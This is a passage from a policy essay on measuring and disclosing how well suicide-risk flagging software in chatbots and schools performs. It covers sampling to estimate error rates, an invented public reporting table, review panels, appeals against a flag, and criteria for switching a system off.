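Suppose a million volunteers take part, and the software has the 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity of the ChatGPT example.

- About 1,500 volunteers show explicit signs of risk. The software flags 1,350 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 others.
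- Clinicians read the chats of 1,000 flagged users and find about 120 true cases. That is enough to estimate the positive predictive value to within about two percentage points.
- The software misses 150 people. Suppose 100 of them are among the 10,000 unflagged users with the highest scores. Clinicians who read the chats of 2,000 of these users should find about 20 missed cases, which implies about 100 in that group.
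- The other 50 are scattered among nearly 980,000 users with low scores. Clinicians could read the chats of 5,000 of them and find no missed cases, but there could still be almost 600 in the whole group.

The company could then say only that its sensitivity was between about 66% and 93%. The public would still learn more from that range than from what companies disclose now. At ten minutes a user, the reading would take about 1,300 hours, or a month's work for eight clinicians. The results could still mislead if volunteers write differently from other users.

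Outside testers should also be able to send scripted conversations from accounts they control. A regulator that ran these tests and recorded how long each account had been linked to a parent would avoid the kind of dispute OpenAI had with the Youth AI Safety Institute.

### A table for the public

After launch, a company could publish a short table every three months. This invented example is for a service with ten million users.

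| Figure | Number |
|---|---|
| People flagged | 20,000 |
| People whose messages a reviewer read | 6,000 |
| Of those, read within an hour | 4,800 |
| Of those, judged false alarms | 3,000 |
| People whose parent or chosen contact got an alert | 1,500 |
| Police visits | 60 |
| Visits that found an attempt or immediate danger | 12 |
| Visits that found no danger | 20 |
| Visits with an unknown outcome | 28 |
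| Known suicides among people flagged | 2 |
| Known suicides and attempts among people not flagged | 9 |

The table would show that half of the reviewed flags were false alarms and that one review in five missed the one-hour target. A company that, like Facebook, didn't track what happened after its calls to the police would have to list all 60 visits under unknown outcomes. The table should count people as well as alerts, because one student can set off dozens of alerts.

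It should also include the results of the follow-up survey and the number of people who didn't answer. Suppose the company surveys 5,000 flagged people, 1,500 reply and 900 of them say the company's response helped. That is 60% of those who replied, but the share among all 5,000 could be anywhere from 18% to 88%.

### Investigating deaths and mistaken visits

An independent panel should investigate suicides among both flagged and unflagged users, and police visits to people who were in no danger. It would need clinicians, engineers, and people who have survived a suicide attempt or received a mistaken visit. If the panel looked only at deaths, it would nearly always find a moment when staff could have acted sooner, and its advice would push the company towards more police visits.

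The panel would need good records. Under Adam's Law, a company that has alerted a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the chats, must keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm. The law doesn't mention the software's scores, the threshold in use at the time or the reviewer's notes. Without these, investigators may not be able to tell whether the software missed the danger or a reviewer did.

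Companies also don't hear about every death. Adam's Law requires them to give outsiders a way to report incidents, which would let a bereaved family or a school report a death.

### Disputing a flag

If police visited a student's home because of an old poem, the student may want the school to correct its record of the incident. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, American parents can ask a school to correct an education record that is inaccurate or misleading, and can have a hearing if it refuses. Students gain these rights at 18. A Gaggle alert in a student's file would probably count as an education record, but one kept by the school's police unit might not. European data protection law and California's privacy law also let people ask companies to correct inaccurate information about them.

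People can't use these rights if they don't know that they were flagged. A workable appeal would go like this:

- Once any danger has passed, the company or school tells the person what triggered the flag and who learned of it.
- The person can dispute the flag and add an explanation.
- Someone who had no part in the original decision replies within ten working days.
- If the flag was wrong, everyone who received the alert gets a correction, and the software stops using the flag in later decisions.

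Disputing a flag shouldn't stop an emergency response, because the Koko trial suggested that some denials are false. If the evidence is unclear, the record can show that the person disputes the flag.

The three-year rule in Adam's Law may also require a company to keep a record that the person wants deleted. The company could store the record separately for investigators, with the correction attached, and remove it from anything that the chatbot or reviewers use.

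### When to switch a system off

Companies and schools should decide before launch what results would make them stop using the system, because it is hard to give up once staff remember a student it seemed to save. They can also switch off one response and keep the others. For example, a company could stop calling the police but continue to show helpline cards.

Suppose a company decides to stop calling the police if fewer than a quarter of police visits find someone attempting suicide or about to. If the true share were a quarter, 40 visits would find ten such cases on average, and four or fewer only about 2% of the time, so a result that low would be a good reason to stop. Eight visits would be too few to judge.

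Other conditions for limiting or stopping a system don't need statistics. If no reviewer is on duty, the software shouldn't contact parents or police by itself. If a school loses its counsellor and can't replace them, it should stop scanning for suicide risk, since nobody can respond properly to the alerts. Schools could also let the contract end after two years unless an independent evaluation finds a benefit. Whoever switches a system off has to tell users and parents, because some of them may be relying on its alerts.

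Courts may sometimes make this decision instead. According to Levy, the penalties under New York's 2026 law could include destroying data as well as shutting down a chatbot. A court that ordered both should first make sure investigators have copies of the records they need.

### What researchers, paediatricians and people at risk recommend

RAND mainly addresses evaluation after an alert, while the Future of Privacy Forum focuses on what schools should do before they buy the software. According to the Forum's 2021 report on its Student Privacy Compass website, a school needs enough mental health staff, a plan for helping the students it identifies, and rules on who can see their information.

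The American Academy of Pediatrics endorsed the Forum's recommendations in January 2025, including that schools consult students and parents and explain what the software tracks. It also suggested that schools consider letting families opt out, which would have helped families like the Reilands in Owasso. The Academy acknowledged that there isn't enough data to know how well the software identifies students at risk. RAND's proposals to track outcomes and share data would do the most to provide that data. The Academy's recommendations don't include a way for students to dispute a flag.

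People who have been suicidal tend to want the person at risk to decide who gets involved. Trans Lifeline and the participants in Ursula Whiteside's focus groups both take this position. A regulator that looked only at error rates could approve a system that identifies suicidal people accurately but sends police to those who had asked it not to. People who have been suicidal should help decide what companies measure, and the public table could show how often staff overrode someone's stated wishes.

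### Objections to disclosure

Published figures can reveal who was flagged. In a school with 300 pupils, a report of one police visit might identify the child to anyone who had seen the police car. Schools can avoid this by combining their figures with figures from other districts and hiding any number below ten, while a regulator sees the exact figures. Finding out how many users died is more intrusive, because someone has to match users' names with death records. A public health agency could do the matching and give the company only the totals.

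Companies also worry that disclosure will expose trade secrets or help people evade detection. California's legislature kept the full audit reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information. Companies can reasonably keep word lists and exact thresholds secret, since a student who knew them could avoid them. But publishing an error rate reveals much less, because a student who learns that the software misses 40% of cases doesn't learn which phrases it misses. Students in Vancouver found workarounds without any published statistics.

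Disclosure might also discourage companies from looking for suicide risk at all. A company that scans and reports honestly might have to disclose that 88% of its flags are wrong, while a competitor that never scans would have no errors to disclose. Lawyers for bereaved families could also use the figures in lawsuits. If reporting is voluntary, the companies that measure most carefully will look the worst, so the same rule should apply to every large company, including those that don't scan.

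An American law from 2005 keeps hospitals' confidential reports to patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits, but patients can still use their original medical records. A similar rule could limit the legal risk by protecting the discussions of a panel that investigates deaths, while still letting families obtain the chats, the scores and the reviewers' decisions.

Disclosure costs are a bigger problem for small companies. Adam's Law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its audits until 2032. But a small companion app can attract isolated teenagers and have no reviewers. The public table would cost far less than an audit because most of its figures come from records that any company should already keep. Small companies could therefore reasonably be required to publish one too.
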